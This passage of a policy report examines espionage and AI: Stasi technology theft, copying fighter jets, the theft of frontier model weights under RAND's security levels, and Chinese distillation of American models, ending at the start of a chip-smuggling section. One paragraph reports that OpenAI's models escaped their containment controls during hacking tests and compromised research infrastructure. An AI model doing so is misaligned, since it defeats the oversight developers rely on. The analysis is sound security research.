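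They also found that espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases where it was furthest behind, they could not detect a benefit. A weaker state has more to gain from a stolen design in principle, as Pakistan's centrifuges suggest, but these results imply that it will often be unable to use what it gets. Most of the benefit came from a few items. Stasi evaluators rated less than 3 per cent of the graded material "very valuable", and that small share had by far the largest effect per item. (Items they rated as low value seemed to help as well, which is hard to explain and suggests that the grades were unreliable.)

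Stealing seems to have displaced some domestic research. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents over the next three years. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information was associated with a fall in patent applications equal to about half the East German average, although this result is statistically weaker than the main one. Fewer patents need not mean less research, because a team that is copying someone else's product has little to patent. But Stokes describes cases where the Stasi clearly hindered domestic development. In 1971 it acquired a prototype of an important new machine for making chips and gave the development work to its own agents, so the industry's engineers didn't gain the experience. He thinks companies grew lazy about solving their own problems because they were certain the Stasi would eventually deliver.

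The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from the Stasi's files that its technical espionage failed because secrecy is incompatible with good research. But Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it produced a net gain, even after allowing for the lost patents. They suggest the return was very high, comparing a benefit of about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988 with a yearly operating budget of about 13.5 million West German and 17.5 million East German marks. That budget greatly understates the real cost. For 1980 alone, the government set aside 60 million marks in hard currency for embargoed and other hard-to-get equipment, and using the stolen chip designs required billions more for laboratories and factories. The espionage probably failed in microchips but produced a net gain for the economy as a whole.

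### Have complex systems become harder to copy?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two Italian scholars of military technology, think latecomers in general now face the difficulty East Germany had. Many theorists of international relations assume that latecomers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that this was true when weapons were simpler but no longer is. Before the First World War, Germany soon built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was still struggling to build fighter aircraft as good as America's, despite extensive cyber-espionage.

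Their explanation is that complex systems fail in small ways that plans do not reveal. They write in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine aircraft. A modern fighter's software runs to millions of lines, and in War on the Rocks they give 5.9 defects per thousand lines as a relatively low error rate. At that rate, every million lines contain 5,900 defects, any of which could matter, and the copier has to find them by testing. They cite as evidence China's problems with engines and software, including those of the J-15, a carrier fighter that China developed from a Russian design.

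Gilli and Gilli explain well why copying is hard, but their further claim that imitation no longer saves time or money does not follow from the example of the fighters. China could be behind the United States and still be years ahead of where it would have been without foreign technology. Glitz and Meyersson's result for electronics is an example of this. Testing the stronger claim would require an estimate of how China would have done on its own.

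The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the article later in 2019 in *Correspondence*, which also includes an answer from the Gillis. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), written for the US Defense Department by the research organisation MITRE, takes a much more favourable view of imitation. It says the Chinese military spends most of its technical effort on absorbing inventions from elsewhere and owes much of what it has achieved to that strategy. Since the Gillis wrote, China has also begun fitting its own engines to the J-20, its first stealth fighter, and has unveiled a second stealth fighter. The Gillis were therefore right that copying would be slow, but the barrier looks lower than it did in 2019.

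This argument applies only partly to AI. It fits a state that steals a training method, because the state still has to find all the small faults itself. Stealing the weights of a finished model is closer to buying the DEC computer from the Bulgarians than to copying the megabit chip, because the developer has already found many of the faults.

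## Theft of AI model weights

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. However, leading developers have suffered break-ins, two strong models have leaked, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its safeguards do not cover the most sophisticated state attacks. A smaller state with good hackers could therefore plausibly steal a frontier model. It would need to already have the chips to run the model, and even then its lead over states that download free models would probably be only a few months.

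### What intruders have taken so far

The best-known incidents differ a good deal in what got out:

- *OpenAI, early 2023.* A hacker entered the company's internal messaging system and obtained employees' discussions of their latest work, but did not reach the core code, according to 21CTO, in *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI’s Internal AI Discussions?*, a summary of a New York Times report. The public heard about it more than a year later, from that report and from follow-ups such as Woollacott, in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

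- *Google, 2022 and 2023.* Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential files to a personal account while he was involved with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not the weights of its models. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

- *Meta, 2023, and Mistral, 2024.* Copies of one strong model from each company appeared online. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts these as at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model getting out for good. Both companies had already given the models to selected outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

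- *Anthropic, spring 2026.* A few contractors at firms that label data for the company got hold of a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was within their reach for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of confirming a tip, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is probably the unauthorised access to Mythos that newspapers reported that spring.

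- *OpenAI, May 2026.* Malware gave intruders access to some of OpenAI's source code and to the certificates it uses to prove that its software is genuine. OpenAI said they had not reached any weights, according to the technology blog technonovaplus' *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack* (2026).

Anthropic could end the contractors' access quickly because Mythos had never left Anthropic's servers. Meta and Mistral could not do the same once their model files were online. Intruders and insiders have mostly taken know-how and credentials from leading developers, while the models that leaked were ones their developers had already distributed.

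The lack of a confirmed state theft of model weights is probably weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most skilled intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Historians needed about 70 years to identify one of the Los Alamos spies. If each weight theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would be about an even chance (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) that three thefts would all stay secret.

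Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed than a document. RAND puts the files of a frontier model in the terabytes, and a developer can watch for transfers of that size. A thief also has to copy the weights, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers the way an engineer can remember a design idea.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND assigns a developer's defences a security level (SL) based on the strongest attacker they would probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each SL includes all the protections of the levels below it.

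| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone and target nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
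| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort by a state attacker they are meant to withstand. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. They rarely mount the larger operations that SL5 is meant to stop, in which a dedicated team prepares for a single target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which attempts to turn SL5 into detailed requirements, describes these attackers as having "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

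A developer that meets RAND's SL3 but not SL4 is exposed to many intelligence agencies around the world, presumably including Russia's, although press coverage of AI espionage is mostly about China. Even a poor country can afford to be good at hacking. RAND cites a claim that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations, or $400 million to $800 million a year, but this figure is uncertain because it seems to come from a defector's account in 2015.

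The scale is based on expert judgement. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states, the attackers relevant to this report.

### The security reviews of 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

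Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and the news agency could not verify the story.

Anthropic's objection to the exact grade is reasonable, because outsiders can miss defences that a company keeps secret, and RAND itself calls the grading of real systems "a challenging and even controversial task". But in a risk report that August, Anthropic had already described sophisticated insiders and states using newly discovered chains of software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard. The dispute is therefore about whether the companies can reliably stop criminals, since nobody involved seems to think they can reliably stop a determined state.

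AI companies could protect their models better, but doing so could slow research. Rosen said that stronger security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive material, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the scale, says that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and loses ground to competitors if it alone slows down to protect one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that data centres able to withstand the best state attackers would require tens of billions of dollars, and says the country is years away from having them.

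Governments may force AI labs to improve their security faster. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself asked governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the companies have also started hiring from American intelligence agencies. Stealing weights may be harder for a smaller state in two or three years than it is now.

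### Does AI bring the theft within reach?

AI models are reducing the resources needed for skilled hacking, which should help smaller states more than great powers, which already have many skilled hackers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that attackers who use AI can work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources". beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare. These companies have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell AI models, some for cyber defence, but they were also warning customers about the dangers of their own products.

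Two incidents at OpenAI give the claim some support. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into the company with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). If three people can do that, so can the intelligence service of almost any state. In the other incident, OpenAI writes that its own models got past the controls meant to contain them during tests of their hacking ability and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. The models started from inside and with reduced safeguards, so an outside attacker would find this harder.

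Getting into a company's network is much easier than stealing its model weights. At SL3, few employees have access to the weights, and those who do must use software that makes copying them difficult.

Defenders can use AI too, and frontier developers get the best models first. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which companies can use new models to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The window may be short, because free models reach the same cyber capabilities about half a year later. A developer therefore has roughly that long to fix the weaknesses its newest model can find. Nevo worries that defenders will adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they need approvals and testing first. This is true of most organisations, though an AI company should be among the quickest.

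AI does less to help a state recruit an insider. Fuchs and Hall were worth more to the Soviet Union than any intercepted message, and a smaller state today would still have to find someone like them. Given RAND's description of the SL4 group, several smaller states could probably attempt a theft already. Better AI will increase that number unless developers' defences improve about as quickly.

### Holding and running a copy

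According to RAND, a thief with a model's weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections before training) to use it. In practice, compute is the main obstacle, because the architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

Loading one copy of a model takes little hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would fit on 25 of them, or on 32 with some memory to spare for running it. At around $30,000 each, 32 chips would cost about a million dollars. The largest models of 2026 may well be several times bigger, but a state would still need only a few hundred chips to load and query one copy.

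Useful scale costs more. RAND's 2024 estimate was that inference cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Suppose that one AI agent writes 50 tokens a second all day:

50 × 86,400 × $0.005 ÷ 1,000 ≈ $22 a day.

A thousand such agents would cost about $8 million a year. The actual cost would probably be higher, because agents also process a lot of input and today's models do more computation per answer, but even $80 million would be modest for a national intelligence service. A state under embargo would need much longer to get the chips than to find the money.

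Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but only part of that fall would help someone who had stolen a model's weights. Some of it comes from faster chips and more efficient software, which make any model cheaper to run, including a stolen one. The rest comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and a thief would get none of that saving without switching to a different model. Within a year or so, a free model that fits on a handful of chips may do the same work as a stolen one that needs dozens, which would remove the reason to run the stolen model.

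Unlike a customer who rents access, the holder of a copy can run the model without the developer's oversight and without some of its safety mechanisms, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out, and nobody can cut off the service. This matters for secret work, since a state would hardly want to send military plans to an American company's servers. But an open-weight model offers the same independence and is free to download, so theft adds only the difference in ability between the stolen model and the open one.

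A thief also gets no support from the model's developer. East Germany's smuggled machines became useless when they broke down because no engineer would come to repair them. Weights don't wear out, and engineers who have run large open-weight models would know most of what they needed to run a stolen one. The thief would probably have to rebuild some of the software around the model, such as the tools that let it search files or run programs, but this is ordinary engineering, and the stolen model could do some of it.

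### What a copy leaves out

A state with a stolen copy of a model's weights can train the model further on its own data, such as text in its national language or a weapons laboratory's records. Users of open-weight models do this routinely, and it takes far less compute than the original training. This produces a specialised version of the same model. To build a better model, the state needs to know how the developer made the original.

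*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise, whereas weights are a single artefact. A thief who takes the weights gets very little of this knowledge, because a finished model does not record which experiments failed or why its developers chose one method over another.

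Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a leading lab's know-how is partly tacit and partly the kind that would fit in a document. A spy could pick up some insights from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Others depend on expertise that only people have. So know-how is easier to steal in pieces than weights are, but much harder to steal whole. The public record fits this fairly well, since the OpenAI intruder got staff discussions and Ding got technical files.

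Developers can limit the damage by letting few people know the full picture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights. Compartmentalisation against the best state attackers could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Such secrecy can also make researchers repeat work already done, as the Soviet bomb project showed.

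The lack of experienced staff is probably the larger obstacle. Even the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos needed five years and thousands of colleagues to build a bomb at home. A state with stolen weights but no experienced training team would start further behind, though it could use the stolen model to help with the work.

### Could a copy speed up the thief's own research?

In every historical case so far, people could easily transfer documents but not skill. A model that can write research code and plan experiments has learned some of that skill, so a thief who copies its weights might, for the first time, get part of a laboratory's tacit knowledge.

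Leading developers evidently find their models useful for AI research. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. If research comes to depend mostly on AI agents, a state with a good copy of such a model and enough compute could do without most of the engineers it cannot hire. It could also train new models on the copy's outputs without a developer monitoring or limiting its use.

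The main argument against a stolen model helping a smaller state catch up in AI research is that the state would still need chips. A model can propose many experiments quickly, but running them takes compute. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that developers use most of their research compute on experiments rather than on final training runs.

A simple formula, which engineers use for computers with many processors, gives a feel for how much this matters. Suppose that people's work takes up a share *s* of the time in a research project, that waiting for chips takes up the rest, and that AI makes the people's part *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

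1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

If AI made human work five times faster, a well-supplied lab where that work takes half of the time would speed up by about 1.7 times. A state so short of chips that human work takes only a fifth of the time would speed up by about 1.2 times, while a state with chips but hardly any engineers, where human work takes four fifths of the time, would speed up by about 2.8 times. These shares are invented, and nobody has published them for a real state. A stolen copy of a model would therefore help most in a state with idle chips and few experts, but states under embargo tend to be short of chips rather than experts.

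The formula may underestimate a state that lacks chips. Scarcity sometimes pushes people to be more efficient, and the state's researchers could use their copy of the model to look for methods that need less compute. Even one good discovery would shorten their wait. It is hard to say how often this would work, because the leading labs are looking for the same savings with the same or better models.

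A state that speeds up its AI research with a stolen model may still fall further behind, because the original developer has the same model, more chips and probably a better model on the way. Free models can also do research work, and a state willing to steal would presumably use them anyway, so the benefit of theft is only what the stolen model adds. This is only a guess, but a stolen copy seems more likely to make a competent second-tier programme somewhat faster than to turn a weak one into a rival of the leading labs.

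### How long the lead over free models lasts

For a state that only wants a working model, the time saved by theft is simple to estimate. Free models reach the level of a given closed model about *g* months after its release. If a stolen copy comes into use *d* months after that release, the state is ahead of what it could have downloaded for about

g − d months.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that *g* is six to seven months for cyber capabilities, so the table uses 6.5 months. It shows the result for several values of the delay *d*, which includes the time needed to steal the weights and get the copy running.

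| Case | d, in months | Lead, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Quick theft, hardware ready | 1 | 5.5 |
| Slower theft, or some work on the hardware | 3 | 3.5 |
| Long wait for chips | 8 | None |
| Theft four months before release, copy in use three months later | −1 | 7.5 |

These leads are much shorter than the one to two years that espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb programme, or the three to five years it may have saved Pakistan. They are also less certain than the decimals suggest. The lag may differ in fields other than hacking, and any error in *g* changes the estimated lead by the same amount. The real lag may also be longer, because a free model can match a closed one on tests and still be worse at long or unusual tasks.

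*Unreleased models.* Stealing a model before its release lengthens the lead, because *d* becomes smaller or even negative. Developers may be making such theft more attractive by holding finished models back for longer, which gives a thief more time with a model before the public has it. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

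Some models are never released. Anthropic, for example, said in August 2026 that it had no plans to release Model 2. For such models, the formula has to count from the date the developer finished the model instead of the release date. Free models might also take longer than usual to catch up, because their developers could not study the unreleased model or train on its outputs. But an unreleased model is not always much better than released ones. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks from Model 2, though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

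The calculation assumes that developers keep publishing strong models. If they all stopped, whether for profit or because governments told them to, free models would stay at their last level and *g* would grow by a month every month. A stolen copy that was ahead of free models on the day of the last release would stay ahead of them indefinitely. With today's lag, a copy of the newest model stolen that day would keep a lead worth about six and a half months of progress, though it would fall further behind the frontier every month. Stopping open releases would therefore make theft more valuable to smaller states, which is a drawback for any government that wants to keep strong models away from them.

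A state could also steal each new model. If a developer released a clearly better model every four months and the thief always needed three months to get its copy working, the thief's best model would always be between three and seven months old. That would keep it ahead of free models almost continuously. East Germany could not keep up this way in chips because copying a chip took longer than a chip generation lasted. Stealing weights could be quick enough, but it would take three successful thefts a year from a company that would tighten its defences as soon as it discovered one. The buyers of Khan's centrifuges could hide an occasional purchase for years but had much more trouble hiding regular ones.

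Even a lead of a few months could have lasting results if the state had a specific use for it. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. American authorities added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet. But some states already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A state that used a stolen model to decrypt those messages would still have the secrets long after free models had caught up.

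## Training on the outputs of rival models

A developer that cannot get a rival's weights can still copy part of what the rival's model does by training another model on its answers. Researchers call this distillation. American companies and officials say that Chinese developers did this to American models on a vast scale in 2026. It very probably helped them, though outsiders can't measure how much. A smaller state would gain less from distillation, because it works best for a developer that already has a good model, and because the state can download the models that several of the Chinese companies publish.

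### What carries over

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the US Senate in April, defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. The model that answers is the teacher and the one that learns is the student. During training, the student reads a question and the teacher's answer, and an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely. If the question is x and the answer consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the algorithm reduces

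−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …,

where p is the probability that the student gives each token. A token the student already expected adds almost nothing to the sum, so the student changes most where it would have answered differently.

A model trained on a rival model's answers can learn how the rival sets out a proof, plans a program or uses a tool. Its owner does not get the rival's weights, and the answers reveal little about how the developer trained the rival or which experiments failed. The owner also still has to supply the chips.

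A developer that trains on a rival's outputs usually also needs a capable model to start from. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights that was among the best open models of its day. Training on o1's answers improved the model, but Alibaba had already done most of the work of building it.

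### How close students get to their teachers

One of the clearest public measurements comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which distilled its own R1 model into several smaller ones in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples. On a hard mathematics contest for American school students, DeepSeek reported these scores:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% |
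| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% |
| Model with 32 billion weights, trained by trial and error without a teacher | 47.0% |

The larger student came close to R1 and did far better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher. But conditions were favourable, because DeepSeek could see all of the teacher's reasoning. American developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Interconnects, a blog about AI research, suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models.

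Distillation worked less well in 2023, when Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers nearly as much as ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and coding showed that the models had mostly learned its style. The results improved a lot when the researchers started with a better model, but only a little when they added more of ChatGPT's answers. Today's open models are much stronger, which may be a large part of why distillation now works better.

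Anthropic says that, in its own research, training on fewer exchanges than Chinese companies have collected produced large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work. It also reports that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities without inheriting the teacher's safeguards, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. These findings would be very important if correct, but Anthropic has given no figures.

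### The campaigns of 2026

Most of the public numbers come from two Anthropic reports, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request to Anthropic's Claude models and the reply.

| Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
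| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The totals can't be ranked fairly because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over its two weeks in July, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average. Its total for those two weeks was 80 times everything Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Either DeepSeek's campaign had grown enormously or Anthropic had become much better at detecting it.

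The same uncertainty affects Alibaba's total of 151 million exchanges. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two counts overlap, but at least 120 million of the exchanges in the later total were not in the June figure. Some of these may be older traffic that Anthropic found afterwards. If most were new, the public accusation did not deter Alibaba.

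Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean data it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research model designs. In those cases the companies used Claude for engineering work, which may be just as valuable as copying its answers.

Anthropic makes these attributions with "high confidence", but only it can see the traffic, so outsiders cannot check them. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, and American intelligence agencies have since backed the general charge.

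On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

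The agencies are probably right that the campaigns happened, but some of the details are unreliable. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list therefore cannot be right as written, though DeepSeek may have used the two models for later versions.

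### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because the number of answers a company collects does not show how much those answers improved its models. The agencies also say that distillation makes development significantly quicker and cheaper, but they do not say by how much.

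They have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The figure also covered only a final training run, and final runs are a small part of what developers spend.

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If the official is right, China's progress depends on American models and better security would slow it, but if the other two are right, the export controls have held China back less than Washington hoped.

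Denain and Wu's spending figures give some support to the second view. The two Chinese companies they examined, MiniMax and Z.ai, are among the six in the advisory, yet both spent most of their research compute on experiments and other work. The evidence is limited because "other work" includes collecting and testing distilled data, and the figures may predate the largest campaigns.

Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average, according to Just Security. A lag of several months could result from distilling each new American model after its release, or from reading published research and hiring well. The size of the lag therefore does not show whether Chinese companies rely on distillation.

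Distillation lets a follower react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. East Germany, by contrast, needed years to start copying a new chip. The think tank CNAS (2026) concludes that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower", which seems about right. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds good training of its own, but the teacher's answers alone will not take it far beyond the teacher. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

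### Is it theft?

American officials increasingly describe distillation as theft. In April 2026 the White House accused China of running campaigns to take American AI capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. When US Commerce Department officials complained about distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

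The Chinese officials are right that developers everywhere use the technique and that it is not in itself illegal. Elon Musk told a California court that AI companies generally distil one another's models and that his own had "partly" used OpenAI's technology, according to TechRound. Critics of Anthropic can also point out that it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Fortune (2026) mentioned that settlement alongside Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese companies.

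OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so a customer who does this without permission may be breaking a contract. Anthropic's stronger complaint is that the companies it accuses committed fraud by using thousands of fake accounts, some of them paid for with stolen cards. If they did, that was illegal regardless of how they used the answers.

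American law is poorly suited to the rest. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, a company suing over trade secrets would struggle to prove that particular answers produced a rival's abilities, and most of the people involved are out of reach of American courts. By July 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to punish foreign distillers with export controls and sanctions. In October a bipartisan group also proposed federal guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

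### What a smaller state could gain

A smaller state can already get much of the benefit of Chinese distillation by downloading Chinese models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all published strong models, which retain whatever they learned from Claude or GPT. To do better, a smaller state would have to distil more skilfully than these companies, which have excellent researchers, strong models and large amounts of compute. Most states probably could not do that for a general-purpose model.

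Small states could more realistically use the outputs of rival models for narrow purposes. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI's models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, and a small country could do the same for its own language. It could also train military systems this way, as Chinese military researchers have done with the outputs of American models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Many such specialised systems could run on modest hardware.

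Chips would be less of an obstacle here than in most of the routes to frontier AI. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for export controls. But the teacher's owner supplies the chips that produce the answers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a state had as many exchanges as Alibaba, with 2,000 tokens in each, and used them all once to train a student with 100 billion weights. On 1,000 H100s, at the 35 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, this would take

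6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴ × 1,000) ≈ 5 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about six days. If the exchanges were ten times longer, it would take two months. Anthropic's argument applies better to everything else a serious developer does, such as training the original student, running experiments and improving the model by trial and error. A state that skipped those steps would have a cheap imitation of somebody else's model and not much of an AI programme.

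There is little public evidence of distillation by developers outside the United States and China. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI said the activity it saw was largely tied to China and occasionally to Russia, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Smaller campaigns elsewhere may have attracted less attention because companies tend to publicise their largest cases.

Anthropic's September report also describes a leak that harmed Russia. DeepSeek had been passing some of its customers' requests on to Claude, apparently without telling them. One customer was an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to the Russian defence ministry, and the operator's requests exposed working credentials for a government database to Anthropic, an American company. A state can avoid this risk by running downloaded weights on its own machines.

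Unlike using stolen weights, distillation depends on continued access to the teacher model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. A state that relied on a foreign teacher could lose its supply of new answers at any time, though it would keep the model it had already trained.

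China's size gives it some protection against harsher penalties. In June 2026 the American government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a worse quarrel with Beijing, Uren writes. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has since threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Few smaller states could make Washington hesitate in the same way.

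## Smuggling of AI chips to China

The largest public record of how much computing power smuggling can deliver comes from China, which is not a smaller state. By the end of 2025, Chinese buyers had probably obtained several hundred thousand advanced AI chips in violation of American export controls, about as much computing power as Elon Musk's xAI held at the time. A smaller state should expect to get far less. It could perhaps smuggle enough chips to run a stolen model, since a few dozen can hold one copy of a two-terabyte model, but probably not enough to train a frontier model of its own.

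The United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rule a year later, and in April 2025 extended it to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. In December 2025, however, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which smugglers had been trying to ship, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained restricted. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so traders there can deal fairly openly.

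### The cases in court

Most public information about particular shipments comes from prosecutors, who have proved only a little of it so far. Criminal complaints and indictments are accusations, and a guilty plea settles the matter only for the person who enters it.

| Case | Goods involved | Reached China | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
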